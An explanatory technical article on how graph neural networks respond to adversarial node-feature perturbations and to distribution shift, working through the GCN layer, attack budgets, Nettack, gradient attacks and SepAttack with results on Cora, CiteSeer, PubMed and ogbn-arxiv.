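# Graph neural networks under adversarial node-feature perturbations and under distribution shift between training and test graphs

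## What does a graph neural network compute, and what do perturbation and distribution shift mean?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some pairs of them. Each node is described by a list of numbers called its features. The network combines each node's features with those of the nodes around it and uses the result to compute a label or a number. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Other applications include social networks, power grids and traffic forecasting. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) treats GNNs as the standard model for relational data.

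An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate edit to the node features, such as adding a few words to a document, that makes a trained GNN output the wrong label. A GNN's predictions can also go wrong under distribution shift, when the graph at deployment differs from the training graph even though nobody has tampered with it.

### A citation network and the GCN layer

The Cora dataset, for example, contains 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links between them. Two matrices represent the papers and their links. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where a citation joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column for each of the 1,433 words in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 where the paper contains the word. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. The task is to predict the classes of papers whose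 labels are missing from the training data.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the architecture that recurs most often in work on attacks and defences, the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each of its layers turns one matrix of node vectors, H⁽ˡ⁾, into the next:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ ), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) and H⁽⁰⁾ = X

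Here Ã = A + I is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that a paper's own features stay in the mixture. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry, dᵢ, counts the links of node i including that self-link. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of trainable weights, the same for every node, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Written out for one paper i, the rule is

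hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

with the sum running over i itself and its neighbours. Suppose a paper has three links, so dᵢ = 4. Its own features enter the sum with weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has dⱼ = 2 and gets weight 1/√8, about 0.35, which is more than the paper gives itself. A neighbour with 99 links has dⱼ = 100 and gets 1/√400, or 0.05. These weights depend only on the links. Whatever words a neighbour contains, sensible or planted, they enter with the same factor.

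After one layer, then, the vector for a paper is a weighted sum of its own words and its neighbours' words, passed through W and σ. The second layer repeats the operation on those sums and so brings in words from papers two links away. With K layers the reach is K links. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two:

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) W⁽¹⁾ )

The softmax turns the seven scores for each paper into probabilities. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to lower the average loss on the labelled papers, of which Cora has only 140, 20 per class. This ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, does not penalise the model for changing its predictions when the features change.

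The links improve accuracy considerably. Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy on Cora for the GCN and 55.1% for a network with the same features but no links. The figures were 70.3% and 46.5% on CiteSeer, another citation network, and 79.0% and 71.4% on the larger PubMed. Because of the links, changing the words of a cited paper also changes an input to the prediction for the paper that cites it.

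Mixing a paper with its neighbours helps most obviously when neighbours tend to share its subject. A graph's homophily is the share of its links that join nodes with the same label. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, class Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed as homophilous. They class two other common test graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, as heterophilous, meaning that links often join nodes with different labels. Several older methods built the assumption that neighbours are similar into the loss function. Kipf and Welling left it out, and their model's weights fit whatever relation between links and labels holds in the training graph, which may differ from the relation in another graph.

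### What the network predicts, and on which graph

Sorting papers by subject is a node-level task, with one prediction per node. Predicting whether a molecule blocks a virus is a graph-level task. The network still computes a vector for every atom, then a readout step pools these vectors into one for the whole molecule. Either kind of task can be classification, where the output is a class, or regression, where it is a number such as solubility. A regression network has no softmax at the end, and its training loss is usually squared or absolute error.

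For classification there is a natural measure of how close a prediction is to flipping. The classification margin of node v is

M_v = g(v)_y − max over c ≠ y of g(v)_c

where g(v)_c is the network's score for class c and y is the true class. Scores of 0.6 for the true class and 0.3 for the runner-up give a margin of 0.3. A negative margin means the prediction is already wrong, and an attacker's job is to push a positive one below zero. Regression offers no such line to cross. The output just moves, and somebody has to decide how large a movement counts as damage.

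In Kipf and Welling's experiments, the 1,000 test papers are in the same graph as the training papers, and training uses the test papers' words and links but not their labels. This is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the trained network runs on nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. This is possible because the weight matrices are the same for all nodes and do not depend on the size of the graph. Molecular prediction is inductive because each new molecule is a new graph. Distribution shift can occur in either setting, since two halves of one citation network can differ as much as two separate networks do.

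### What an attacker may do

An attack on a GNN can alter links, add fake nodes or change node features. A feature perturbation adds a change ΔX to the feature matrix X and leaves the adjacency matrix A unchanged.

Attacks differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the features that a trained network receives at test time, while its weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the network trains on it. Poisoning is harder to compute because the effect of each candidate edit depends on the weights that training would then produce. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that the two overlap in the transductive setting, because test nodes take part in training and an edit to a test node therefore also poisons the training data. They conclude that evasion with frozen weights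 is unrealistic in that setting. It is a much more realistic threat when an operator trains a network once and then runs it on new graphs for months.

The attacker also chooses between a targeted attack, which aims at particular nodes, and a global (or untargeted) attack, which aims to reduce overall accuracy. For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues separate the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose data the attacker can edit. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, which has no counterpart for independent data points, the attacker cannot edit the target and works through other nodes. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the classification of an account he does not control.

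Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters, the training input and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training labels but not the parameters, and can use the labels to train a surrogate model on which to work out the edits before using them against the real network. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but has the graph and its features and can query the network for outputs. If the network includes a defence, it also matters a great deal whether the attacker knows about it. An attack designed around a specific defence is called adaptive, and testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks is an easy test.

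### Budgets for words and budgets for continuous values

Without a limit on edits, an attacker could replace a paper's features with those of a paper from another class, and the changed prediction would not be an error. Every attack therefore has a budget. Zügner and colleagues add the absolute changes to all entries of X to the number of altered links and require the total to stay below Δ. If the links are fixed and the features are restricted to 0 and 1, this total is the number of flipped entries.

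Work on images usually sets a different limit, a small maximum change ε per pixel, often below 0.1. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain that this fails for word indicators because flipping a 0/1 entry changes it by exactly 1. Any ε below 1 permits no edits, while an ε of 1 permits every entry to flip at once. They instead limit the number of flips, with a local budget q for each node and a global budget Q for the whole neighbourhood used for the target's prediction. Both limits apply, so with q = 5 and Q = 12, an attacker could change five words in each of two papers and two words in a third. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses the same two limits. Even small budgets allow too many perturbations to check one by one, since there are about 50 trillion ways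 to flip exactly five of the 1,433 entries for a single paper in Cora.

For continuous features, the budget has to limit the size of the changes. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) includes ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of computer-science papers. Each paper has 128 real-valued features, obtained by averaging numerical vectors for the words in its title and abstract. If the budget limited only the number of changed entries, an attacker could set one of them to a million. The budget can instead limit the largest change to any entry (the maximum norm) or the Euclidean length of the change to each node's vector. Either type of budget can also cap the number of nodes the attacker may edit.

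How much a perturbation budget allows depends on the scale of the features. A shift of 0.1 is large for a feature that varies between 0 and 0.2 but trivial for one that varies between −50 and 50. Preprocessing can also change the size and number of perturbations. Kipf and Welling normalise each row of X before training. If that means dividing by the row's sum, a paper with 20 words has entries of 0.05, and adding one word lowers all of them to about 0.048, so a single flip in the raw data makes 21 small changes to the network's input. A small norm also doesn't guarantee a realistic edit, because a slightly shifted 128-number vector may not match any title and abstract that someone could write.

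### Shift without an adversary

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data, P_S, and the one that produced the test data, P_T. Hu and colleagues built such a shift into ogbn-arxiv by splitting its papers by date, with training papers from 2017 or earlier and test papers from 2019 onwards. Their GCN reached 71.74% accuracy on this split, compared with 73.54% when they split the same papers at random in the same proportions.

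*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies two standard categories of distribution shift to graphs. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(A, X), differs between training and test, while the relation of inputs to labels, P(Y | A, X), stays the same. Training on molecules with certain ring systems and testing on molecules with others is close to a pure covariate shift, because whether a given molecule inhibits a virus does not depend on which set it is in. The change may be in the features, the pattern of links or the size of the graphs.

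In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Authors and moderators assign the subject areas of arXiv papers by hand. If they began to file under machine learning the kind of paper they used to file under statistics, a new paper with the same words and citations as an old one would have a different correct label. Zhang and colleagues also count changes in P(A, X | Y) as concept shift, which makes it harder to separate from covariate shift, since the typical inputs for a class can change merely because inputs in general have changed. The distinction matters for remedies because one correct rule still fits both training and test data under a pure covariate shift, while there may be no such rule under a concept shift. Real data often contain both kinds of shift, and a drop in accuracy like the one on ogbn-arxiv does not show how much of each is present.

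Perturbation and shift both place the network on inputs unlike its training data, but they pose different mathematical problems. An attack with budget B on a node with label y is a maximum:

max over ΔX in B of loss( f(A, X + ΔX), y )

A shift is an average, taken over a distribution that nobody chose in order to do harm:

expected loss( f(A, X), y ) for (A, X, y) drawn from P_T

An attacker may be limited to changing five words in one paper, but will choose the five that do the most damage to the prediction. A distribution shift may alter every row of X and most of the links, by any amount, but it isn't aimed at the network's weak points. Because B limits the attack, one can hope to prove a statement about it from the weights, the graph and B alone. A proof about a shift requires an assumption about how far P_T may lie from P_S, and the data do not supply that assumption. Random noise of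 limited size is bounded like an attack but isn't aimed at weak points, so good accuracy under noise is weak evidence of safety against an attacker.

### The datasets that recur

Feature attacks are usually tested on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. CiteSeer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 3,703 word features and six classes. PubMed has 19,717 papers, 44,338 links, 500 word features and three classes. Figures for "Cora" or "CiteSeer" in two studies may refer to different graphs. Zügner and colleagues, for example, ran their attacks on a variant called Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers in its largest connected part, and on a version of CiteSeer cut down to 2,110 papers. Citing an earlier audit, Hu and colleagues report that 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of CiteSeer's leak information between features and labels. A network's reliance on particular words in these graphs may partly reflect that leakage.

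The ogbn-arxiv graph is far larger, with 169,343 papers, 1,166,243 links and 40 subject areas. Researchers use it mainly to test models under distribution shift over time.

The molecular datasets contain many small graphs. The ogbg-molhiv dataset has 41,127 molecules, averaging 25.5 atoms, each labeled by whether it inhibits HIV. The larger ogbg-molpcba dataset has 437,929 molecules with 128 labels each. Both come with a scaffold split, which puts molecules with different scaffolds in the training and test sets. *BenchMake* (2025) defines a scaffold as a molecule's core ring system plus the atoms that connect the rings, with side chains removed. Scores on ogbg-molhiv are usually ROC-AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 50%. Other datasets are for regression, such as MOLLIPO, where the target is a molecule's measured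 lipophilicity, or how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water.

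## Why can a small change to node features change a prediction?

A GCN's score for a class is roughly a weighted sum over every feature of every node within reach. For a Cora paper with 30 other papers within two links, each paper has 1,433 features, so the sum has more than 44,000 terms. An edit that shifts many of these terms slightly in the same direction can change the total a lot. The size of the change depends on the links, which determine how much of the edit reaches the target, and on the weights, which determine how strongly the scores respond.

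### Following a change through the layers

The ReLU steps make the exact effect of an edit awkward to write down, so Zügner and colleagues used a surrogate model in which the identity function replaces ReLU. Without ReLU, each layer just multiplies by Â on the left and by a weight matrix on the right. Before the softmax, L layers in a row give

scores = Â^L X W, where W = W⁽⁰⁾ W⁽¹⁾ ⋯ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾

The combined matrix W has one row per feature and one column per class. Putting X + ΔX in place of X and subtracting the original scores leaves

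change in scores = Â^L ΔX W

For a target node v with true class y and rival class c, the gap between the two scores moves towards the rival by

Σ_u [Â^L]_vu · Σ_j ΔX_uj (W_jc − W_jy)

where u runs over nodes and j over features. The effect of changing one entry is therefore the size of the change times two numbers: a link factor, [Â^L]_vu, and a weight difference, W_jc − W_jy. Suppose a word has a weight difference of 0.5 and the attacker adds it to a paper whose link factor is 0.2. The gap moves by 0.1. A paper more than L links from the target has a link factor of zero.

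In this model the effects of separate entries add up, so an attacker with a budget of five flips and a fixed rival class can rank the permitted flips by their effect and take the top five. The words with the largest weight differences tend to be ones that a reader would also associate with another class. In papers on neural networks, the words that Zügner and colleagues' attack changed most often included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", and probabilistic models are a separate class in the same dataset.

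The real network departs from this formula because ReLU turns each hidden unit at each node on or off. If an edit is too small to switch any unit, the real network also responds linearly, but only the units that are on transmit the change. A larger edit switches some units, which changes how the network responds to further edits.

### How much of the change the links carry

Mean aggregation, a simpler layer than the GCN's, makes the role of the links easier to see. It replaces a node's features with the average over the node and its d neighbours. Suppose a linear scorer follows, and the score gap between two classes depends on 1,000 weights of size 0.02, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes each of the target's features by 0.05 in whichever direction is harmful. Before averaging, each change shifts the gap by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so a thousand of them shift it by 1.

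Averaging then divides this change by d + 1, so the gap moves by 0.5 for a node with one neighbour and by 0.1 for a node with nine. If the margin is 0.3, a single edit overturns the prediction only for the node with one neighbour. For the node with nine, the attacker has to make the same kind of edit at four of the ten nodes being averaged (the node and its neighbours), because three edits only bring the margin to zero.

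A second layer of averaging spreads the weight over more nodes. Suppose every node has nine neighbours and the graph has no short cycles. The target's own features again have weight 0.1, because ten two-step paths lead from the target back to itself, each with weight 0.01. One stays at the target for both steps, and the other nine go to a neighbour and return. Each neighbour has weight 0.02, and each of the 72 nodes two links away has weight 0.01. Editing the target and all nine of its neighbours now moves the gap by only 0.28, too little to overturn a margin of 0.3. With a third layer, the weight of the target's own features falls to 0.028.

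*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, namely one node's sensitivity to another as a fraction of its sensitivity to all nodes. It treats a rapid fall in this fraction with depth as a key sign of over-squashing, the loss of information when a network compresses a growing neighbourhood into a fixed-length vector. Over-squashing is usually a defect, since a distant node may hold information the prediction needs, but the same dilution of each node's influence protects against an attacker who controls only a few nodes.

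How much one node can influence another depends on the number of routes between them as well as their distance. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) bounds this influence by the effective resistance between the two nodes. Effective resistance is a quantity from electrical circuit theory that is low when many short routes join two points. Two nodes with many common neighbours can therefore influence each other more than two nodes joined by a single chain of the same length.

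Similar limits hold with ReLU. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) proves that after m layers, a node's sensitivity to another node's features is at most c^m times an entry of the m-th power of a matrix built from the links, where c is a constant that depends on the weights. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a bound for GCNs that multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices, the budget, and a sum over walks. A walk is a route along links that may revisit nodes, and each walk in the sum is weighted by the normalised weights of its links. They conclude that feature attacks have more effect in dense graphs, where there are more walks. This conclusion looks too general, because the normalisation offsets the number of walks. If every node has the same number of links, the normalised walks from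 a node sum to 1, whatever that number is.

The size of the weights matters only relative to the margin. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that in the linearised network, halving the weights W halves the effect of every perturbation but also halves every margin. The same edits therefore flip the same predictions.

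### The best perturbation of the linearised network

Mafi and colleagues also ask which perturbation moves the scores of the whole graph the most. They solve this problem:

maximise ‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂² subject to ‖ΔX‖_F² ≤ γ

The Frobenius norm ‖ΔX‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so γ limits the total squared change. The spectral norm ‖·‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The solution is

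ΔX* = √γ · v₁ w₁ᵀ

Here v₁ has one entry per node, proportional to √dᵢ. The vector w₁ has one entry per feature and points in the direction that W magnifies most. Both have length 1. A matrix of this form has rank one, so every node receives the same pattern of feature changes, differing only in size. A paper with 99 links (dᵢ = 100) gets a change five times as large as a paper with three links (dᵢ = 4). Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle because v₁ depends only on the graph and w₁ only on the weights.

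The proof starts from the symmetry of Â. Its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N are perpendicular to one another and span the whole space, so any perturbation has the form ΔX = Σᵢ vᵢεᵢᵀ, where εᵢ is a vector over the features. The budget becomes Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖² ≤ γ. Multiplying by Â^L scales the i-th term by ηᵢ^L, where ηᵢ is the eigenvalue that belongs to vᵢ, and so

‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂² ≤ Σᵢ ηᵢ^(2L) ‖Wᵀεᵢ‖²

Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. Then ‖Wᵀεᵢ‖² is at most λ₁‖εᵢ‖², with equality when εᵢ points along w₁. The right-hand side therefore can't exceed λ₁γ times the largest ηᵢ^(2L). A perturbation reaches this limit if it puts the entire budget on the eigenvector with the largest ηᵢ^(2L), in the direction w₁.

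The eigenvector needed here has entries √dⱼ. When Â multiplies this vector, entry i of the result is the sum of √dⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) over node i and its neighbours. Each of these dᵢ terms equals 1/√dᵢ, so they add up to √dᵢ. The vector is therefore unchanged, and its eigenvalue is 1. By a standard result, no eigenvalue of a normalised adjacency matrix is larger than 1 in absolute value, so the maximum is λ₁γ, whatever the number of layers.

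The theorem applies to a simplified problem in which Mafi and colleagues drop ReLU and let the entries of ΔX take any value. For 0/1 features, the squared Frobenius norm of a set of flips equals the number of flips, so the relaxed problem includes every permitted attack. Its optimum, however, changes almost every word entry in almost every paper by a small fraction, which 0/1 features don't allow. To get an attack on actual words, they rank the possible flips by the product of the two factors and take the highest.

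They also claim that the optimum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound for the real network, reasoning that ReLU never magnifies a difference. This claim is wrong for networks with two or more layers. For example, suppose a single node has no neighbours and one feature x. If the first layer produces x and −x and the second layer adds the two hidden values, the combined weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the linearised network doesn't respond to x. With ReLU the output is |x|, and changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. The value λ₁γ therefore doesn't guarantee safety. A valid bound has to multiply the norms of the separate weight matrices, which gives √2 × √2 = 2 in this example. Abbahaddou and colleagues use such a product, though with different norms.

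Another reservation is that the theorem maximises the total change in the scores rather than the number of wrong predictions. Under ΔX*, the linearised scores of every node shift in the same direction, by an amount proportional to √dᵢ. If the shift favours the class "theory", correctly labelled theory papers keep their label, and the part of the budget used on them causes no errors. Mafi and colleagues try both ΔX* and −ΔX* and keep whichever causes more errors. Even so, at their largest budget on PubMed, a perturbation spread evenly over all nodes and features caused slightly more errors than the theoretical optimum. On Cora-ML, a gradient-based attack on the real network lowered accuracy by 76 points, compared with 57 for the theoretical optimum.

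Some of the experiments, as reported, also fall outside the theorem. The proof showed that a symmetric normalised adjacency matrix has a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1, but Mafi and colleagues report values between 2.23 and 2.30 for three graphs of university web pages from the WebKB collection. They associate these values with the graphs' low homophily, but homophily can't alter the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix, because Â contains no labels. Perhaps the one-way links between web pages made the matrix asymmetric, in which case its largest singular value can exceed 1. Whatever the cause, the attack's success on these graphs is a purely empirical result.

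### Why highly connected nodes spread changes but are hard targets

According to the theorem, the largest changes occur at the nodes with the most links. Yet Zügner and colleagues found that such nodes are slightly harder to attack. Their attack combined link and feature edits, and it was allowed more edits on targets with more links. Even so, 5% of targets with more than 100 links were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with 0.3% of targets with one to five links.

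The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns the influence a node has on the whole graph, while how hard a target is to attack depends on the influence it receives. Consider a hub with 99 links in a graph where every other node has three. In one GCN layer, the hub's features enter each neighbour's sum with weight 0.05, as in the earlier GCN example, which adds up to about 5 over 99 neighbours. An ordinary node away from the hub contributes to four sums, including its own, with weight 0.25 each, for a total of 1. When an attacker pushes the whole graph in one direction, a change at the hub therefore has about five times the total effect of the same change at an ordinary node. However, the hub's features have a weight of only 0.01 in its own sum, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary node.

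With two layers, the hub's neighbours absorb a good deal of its features, because they have few other inputs, and return them to the hub in the second layer. This raises the hub's weight on its own features to about 0.25, the same as for an ordinary node. The large total weight of its other inputs still protects the hub. The weights that enter its score sum to about 4, compared with 1 for an ordinary node, so its own features make up 6% of the total instead of 25%. If most of the other inputs support the correct class, the hub has a large margin, and edits to the hub alone have to overcome it.

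This protection depends on homophily, so a hub whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes lacks it. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, derive a bound on a GCN's error and conclude from it that well-connected nodes in large classes are easier to predict. They also conclude that links can make up for noisy features when linked nodes share labels. When they replaced all of PubMed's features with random numbers and trained a GCN on them, it still reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 88.9% with the real features.

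For an attacker with a single target, Mafi and colleagues replace the √dᵢ pattern with a separate optimum. The size of the change at each node is proportional to that node's link factor for the target, and the feature direction is the difference between the weights of the two classes. A hub at the far end of the graph therefore receives no change.

### Why random changes do less harm than chosen ones

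In the example with 1,000 weights, suppose the direction of each change is random. The target's features still all change by 0.05, but the thousand contributions of 0.001 now have mixed signs and largely cancel. Their sum is typically about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, instead of 1. If all ten nodes in the neighbourhood receive independent noise of this kind, averaging reduces the typical effect to 0.01. Chosen changes of the same size at the same ten nodes move the gap by 1. They can therefore overcome a margin of 0.3, which is 30 times the typical effect of the random changes.

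Mafi and colleagues tested the same contrast on trained two-layer GCNs with ReLU. They kept the Frobenius norm of the perturbation at 10, or about 0.0035 per entry on Cora-ML, and replaced the graph factor v₁, the weight factor w₁, or both with random vectors. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | No perturbation | Both random | Only v₁ chosen | Only w₁ chosen | Both chosen |
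|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| CiteSeer | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| PubMed | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

A random perturbation of this size has practically no effect on any of the four graphs, while the chosen one causes a drop of 12 to 57 points. The feature direction matters more than how the perturbation is allocated over nodes, since even the best allocation has no effect if the direction is random. A random allocation with the right feature direction still causes a drop of about 11 points on Cora-ML and PubMed.

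The linearised formula suggests why. On Cora-ML the matrix W has seven columns, one per class, so at most seven independent directions in the space of 2,879 features can change any score. A random direction has only about 5% of its length in that subspace. Changes to different nodes cancel much less because a neighbourhood contains tens of nodes, not thousands. In the graph where every node has nine neighbours, giving each node's change a random sign still leaves 32% of the full effect after one layer and 14% after two.

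Cancellation matters less when only a few words are flipped. If all words had equal weights, five flips with random signs would typically have about 2.2 (√5) times the effect of a single flip, and five flips with aligned signs would have five times the effect of a single flip. An attacker who flips words gains more from choosing the few words with large weight differences, in papers with large link factors, than from aligning the signs.

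Averaging over neighbours cancels errors only if they are independent. If a faulty sensor model raises the same reading by the same amount at every node, averaging does not reduce the error. Its effect on a prediction depends on how the error happens to align with the model's weights.

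## How are feature attacks on graph classifiers built, and how much accuracy do they cost?

A feature attacker must choose which nodes to edit and which of their features to change. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to make both choices. Without the weights, the attacker trains a surrogate model or relies on the graph's edges. Reported damage ranges from a few misclassified nodes to the loss of nearly all accuracy, and much of that variation comes from how large a change each experiment allowed.

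### Nettack: greedy edits on a linear surrogate

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, was the first attack built for graphs with node features. The attacker needs the graph and some labels but not the real network's weights, because the attack trains its own linear surrogate, Â²XW. Nettack scores each permitted word flip, link addition or link deletion by how far it moves the surrogate's score gap at the target node. It makes the best edit, updates the graph and repeats until the budget runs out. The score of a word flip is the link factor from Â² times the weight difference from W, so scoring thousands of words takes little compute.

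A limit on the number of edits doesn't stop such an attack from planting absurd words. Zügner and colleagues therefore allow a new word only if it fits the words already in the paper. They build a second graph in which the nodes are words and a link joins two words that have appeared in the same paper. For a paper u with the set of words S_u, they compute

p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) Σ_{j ∈ S_u} E_ij / d_j

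where E_ij is 1 if words i and j have appeared together, and d_j is the number of words that j has appeared with. This is the chance of reaching word i by picking one of the paper's words at random and following one of its links at random. The attack may add word i if p is more than half the highest value possible, which a word reaches by having appeared with every word in S_u. Deletions are always allowed because they create no new combinations.

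The test gives more weight to words that have appeared with few others. If a paper contains four words that have appeared with 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 others, the reciprocals are 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001, which add up to 0.171. A new word needs more than half of that, 0.0855, to pass (the factor 1/4 cancels). A word that has appeared with only the first of the four gets 0.1 and passes, while one that has appeared with only the other three gets 0.071 and fails.

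The test changes which words the attack uses. Without it, the attack often added words that no paper in the class contained, such as "david" for neural networks and "chemical" for probabilistic models. With the test, it used words such as "bayesian", which 28 of the neural-network papers already contained. The test is still a weak substitute for a human reader because it checks pairs of words, and as the example shows, one suitable pairing can be enough for a word to pass.

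Zügner and colleagues compared the separate effects of feature edits and link edits only on the surrogate model. Link edits moved the score gap further, but a mixture of both worked best, needing about three edits to cause a misclassification. This makes sense, since a new link to a paper from another class brings in all of that paper's words, while a feature edit changes one entry.

The well-known accuracy figures for Nettack come from attacks that edit both links and features, so they don't measure how much harm feature edits do by themselves. When the attack could make two more edits than the target had links, a GCN retrained on the edited Cora-ML graph classified 1% of the targets correctly, down from 90%. When the attack could edit only five neighbours of the target, the GCN classified 67% correctly.

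### Following the gradient

An attacker with the weights can skip the surrogate and differentiate the real network's loss with respect to every entry of X. The result is a matrix G of the same shape as X, and a small step along G raises the loss faster than any other step of the same length. The fast gradient method (FGM) spends the whole budget δ on one such step:

ΔX = δ · G / ‖G‖_F

The gradient G is only accurate near the starting point, because a long step switches ReLU units on and off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes G after each one. Despite the method's name, the steps in an attack increase the loss. Whenever the total change exceeds length δ, PGD scales it back to δ. Mafi and colleagues use 40 steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network.

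This method works poorly on word indicators because an entry can only change from 0 to 1 or back, and the slope at 0 may be a poor guide to the loss at 1. IG-Attack, from 2019, instead averages the gradient at several points between the current value and the flipped one. With enough points, the average equals the actual change in the loss from a single flip. The attacker then flips the entries with the best averages. This requires many gradient computations for each target.

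### Flipping five words

Mafi and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, SepAttack, which uses the closed-form optimum of the linearised network instead of a search. For attacks on single targets, they measured the success rate on 40 correctly classified test nodes per dataset, in five runs, allowing each attack to flip only the target's own words. The table gives these rates in per cent.

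| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | CiteSeer, 5 flips | Time per target, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 13.0 | 23.0 | 19.5 | 5 ms |
| Nettack | 8.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack | 3.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 154 s |

Even the strongest of the three attacks left more than three quarters of the targets on Cora correctly classified. Only 1% stayed correctly classified under Nettack, which edits both links and features. This suggests that the link edits caused most of Nettack's misclassifications, although the two experiments differ in dataset, budget and retraining.

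SepAttack's lead over Nettack is weak evidence that it is the better method. Five runs with 40 targets make 200 attempts, so 23.0% against 19.5% is 46 successes against 39. The lead on CiteSeer is larger, at 39 against 21. But when an attacker can edit only the target, the link factor is the same for every word, and both methods should rank the words by the same weight difference, so better optimisation can't explain much of the gap. A more likely explanation is that SepAttack uses the weights of the network under attack, while Nettack normally trains a separate surrogate. Nettack's co-occurrence test, if it was switched on, would also have ruled out some useful words. Mafi and colleagues averaged IG-Attack's gradients over only three points, which may have weakened it.

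SepAttack is about 70 times as fast as Nettack. It also did nearly as well without changing the target's own features. Flipping five words among the neighbours' features succeeded for 19.0% of the Cora targets, which fits the earlier observation that a neighbour with few links can have more weight in a GCN layer than the node itself.

### Changing every entry a little

In their other main experiment, Mafi and colleagues attack the whole graph. The attacker may change any entries of X, as long as the Frobenius norm of the total change is at most 10. The last three columns give the accuracy loss in percentage points.

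| Dataset | Original features | Accuracy before (%) | SepAttack | FGM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0/1 | 82.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | 0/1 | 74.6 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | continuous | 86.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD lowers accuracy the most on all four graphs. On Cora-ML it leaves about 9% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing among seven classes. SepAttack pushes every node in the same feature direction, whereas PGD and the single-step FGM use gradients, which can push a theory paper towards one class and a neural-network paper towards another. FGM also lowers accuracy more than SepAttack on CiteSeer and PubMed.

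SepAttack was more effective than PGD on the three small WebKB graphs. On Wisconsin, it raised the error rate from 47.1% to 73.7%, while PGD raised it to 65.9%. PGD could have found the same perturbation, so its lower average means that its search got stuck. PGD's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with 2.6 for SepAttack. A defender who tests a network with PGD alone could overestimate the network's robustness.

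A whole-graph attack with a budget of 10 lowers accuracy on Cora-ML by 50 to 76 points, while five flips in a single-target attack succeed against 23% of targets. One reason for the gap is that the whole-graph attacker can change all 8 million entries of Cora-ML's feature matrix, so every paper in a neighbourhood pushes the prediction the same way. The single-target attacker can change only five entries in one paper, and the unedited neighbours counteract the change. The dataset also matters. On Cora itself, SepAttack's whole-graph version lowers accuracy by 17.2 points, a loss of 21% of the originally correct predictions, which is close to the success rate of the five flips.

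The size of the budget is harder to judge because Mafi and colleagues don't report the norm of X, which depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose every Cora paper contains 20 vocabulary words, which is close to the real average. With 0/1 entries, the norm of X is √(2,708 × 20), or about 233, and the budget of 10 is 4% of it. If preprocessing divides each row by its sum, each 1 becomes 0.05, the norm falls to 11.6, and the budget is 86% of it.

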